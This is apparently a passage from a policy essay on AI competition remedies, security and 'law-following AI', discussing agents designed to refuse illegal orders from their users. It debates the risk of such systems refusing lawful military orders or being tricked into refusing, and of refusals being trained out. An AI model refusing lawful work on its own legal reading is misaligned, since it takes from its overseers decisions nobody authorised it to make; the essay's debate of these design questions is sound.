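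These remedies can conflict with privacy. When a court orders a company to share what people searched for, more organisations hold that data. Competition also makes it easier for a government to replace a supplier that refuses a request, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Having more suppliers would reduce the power of AI companies but could increase the power of an agency that buys from them. A rule that applied to all suppliers would avoid this problem.

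Many security officials prefer large companies, which can afford to protect their models from foreign spies and to compete with China. Splitting a leading developer in two might well make models easier to steal from both halves. This concern is a poor argument against banning exclusive contracts or switching fees, because those bans would not make a developer smaller. But none of these remedies would do much to weaken TSMC's position, which rests on factories that competitors have been unable to match.

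### AI systems that refuse illegal orders

If AI takes over work that officials and soldiers now do, it could also take over their duty to refuse an illegal order. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors propose designing AI agents to obey a broad set of laws even when their users tell them not to. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which would do anything for the person in charge if they could avoid getting caught. They consider following the law especially important for AI that exercises government power.

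Commanders may worry that a system would refuse a lawful order during an attack, or that an enemy would trick it into refusing with false legal claims. Memorandum 11's rule against suppliers stopping a system reflects a similar fear. Designers could reduce the risk by limiting refusals to plainly illegal acts, such as firing on a peaceful crowd, and by having the system pass doubtful cases to a human officer. Soldiers already work under a comparable rule. The government would still have to approve the design, and a leader planning a coup would have reason to withhold approval or have the refusals trained out, so an independent body would need to test each new version.

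It is also uncertain whose view of the law the system should follow. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers approved interrogation methods that are now widely regarded as torture, and an AI that deferred to the government's lawyers would have helped carry them out. But an AI that followed its own interpretation would be exercising a power nobody had voted to give it. The sensible middle course is for the system to follow court rulings and clear statutes, and refer everything else to people.

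Even an AI system that always obeyed the law would do little to limit legal surveillance. If an official asked it to trace everyone who had visited a mosque, using location data the agency had bought, it might find no law that clearly forbade the request. It would refuse only if Congress had already restricted the purchase or the search.
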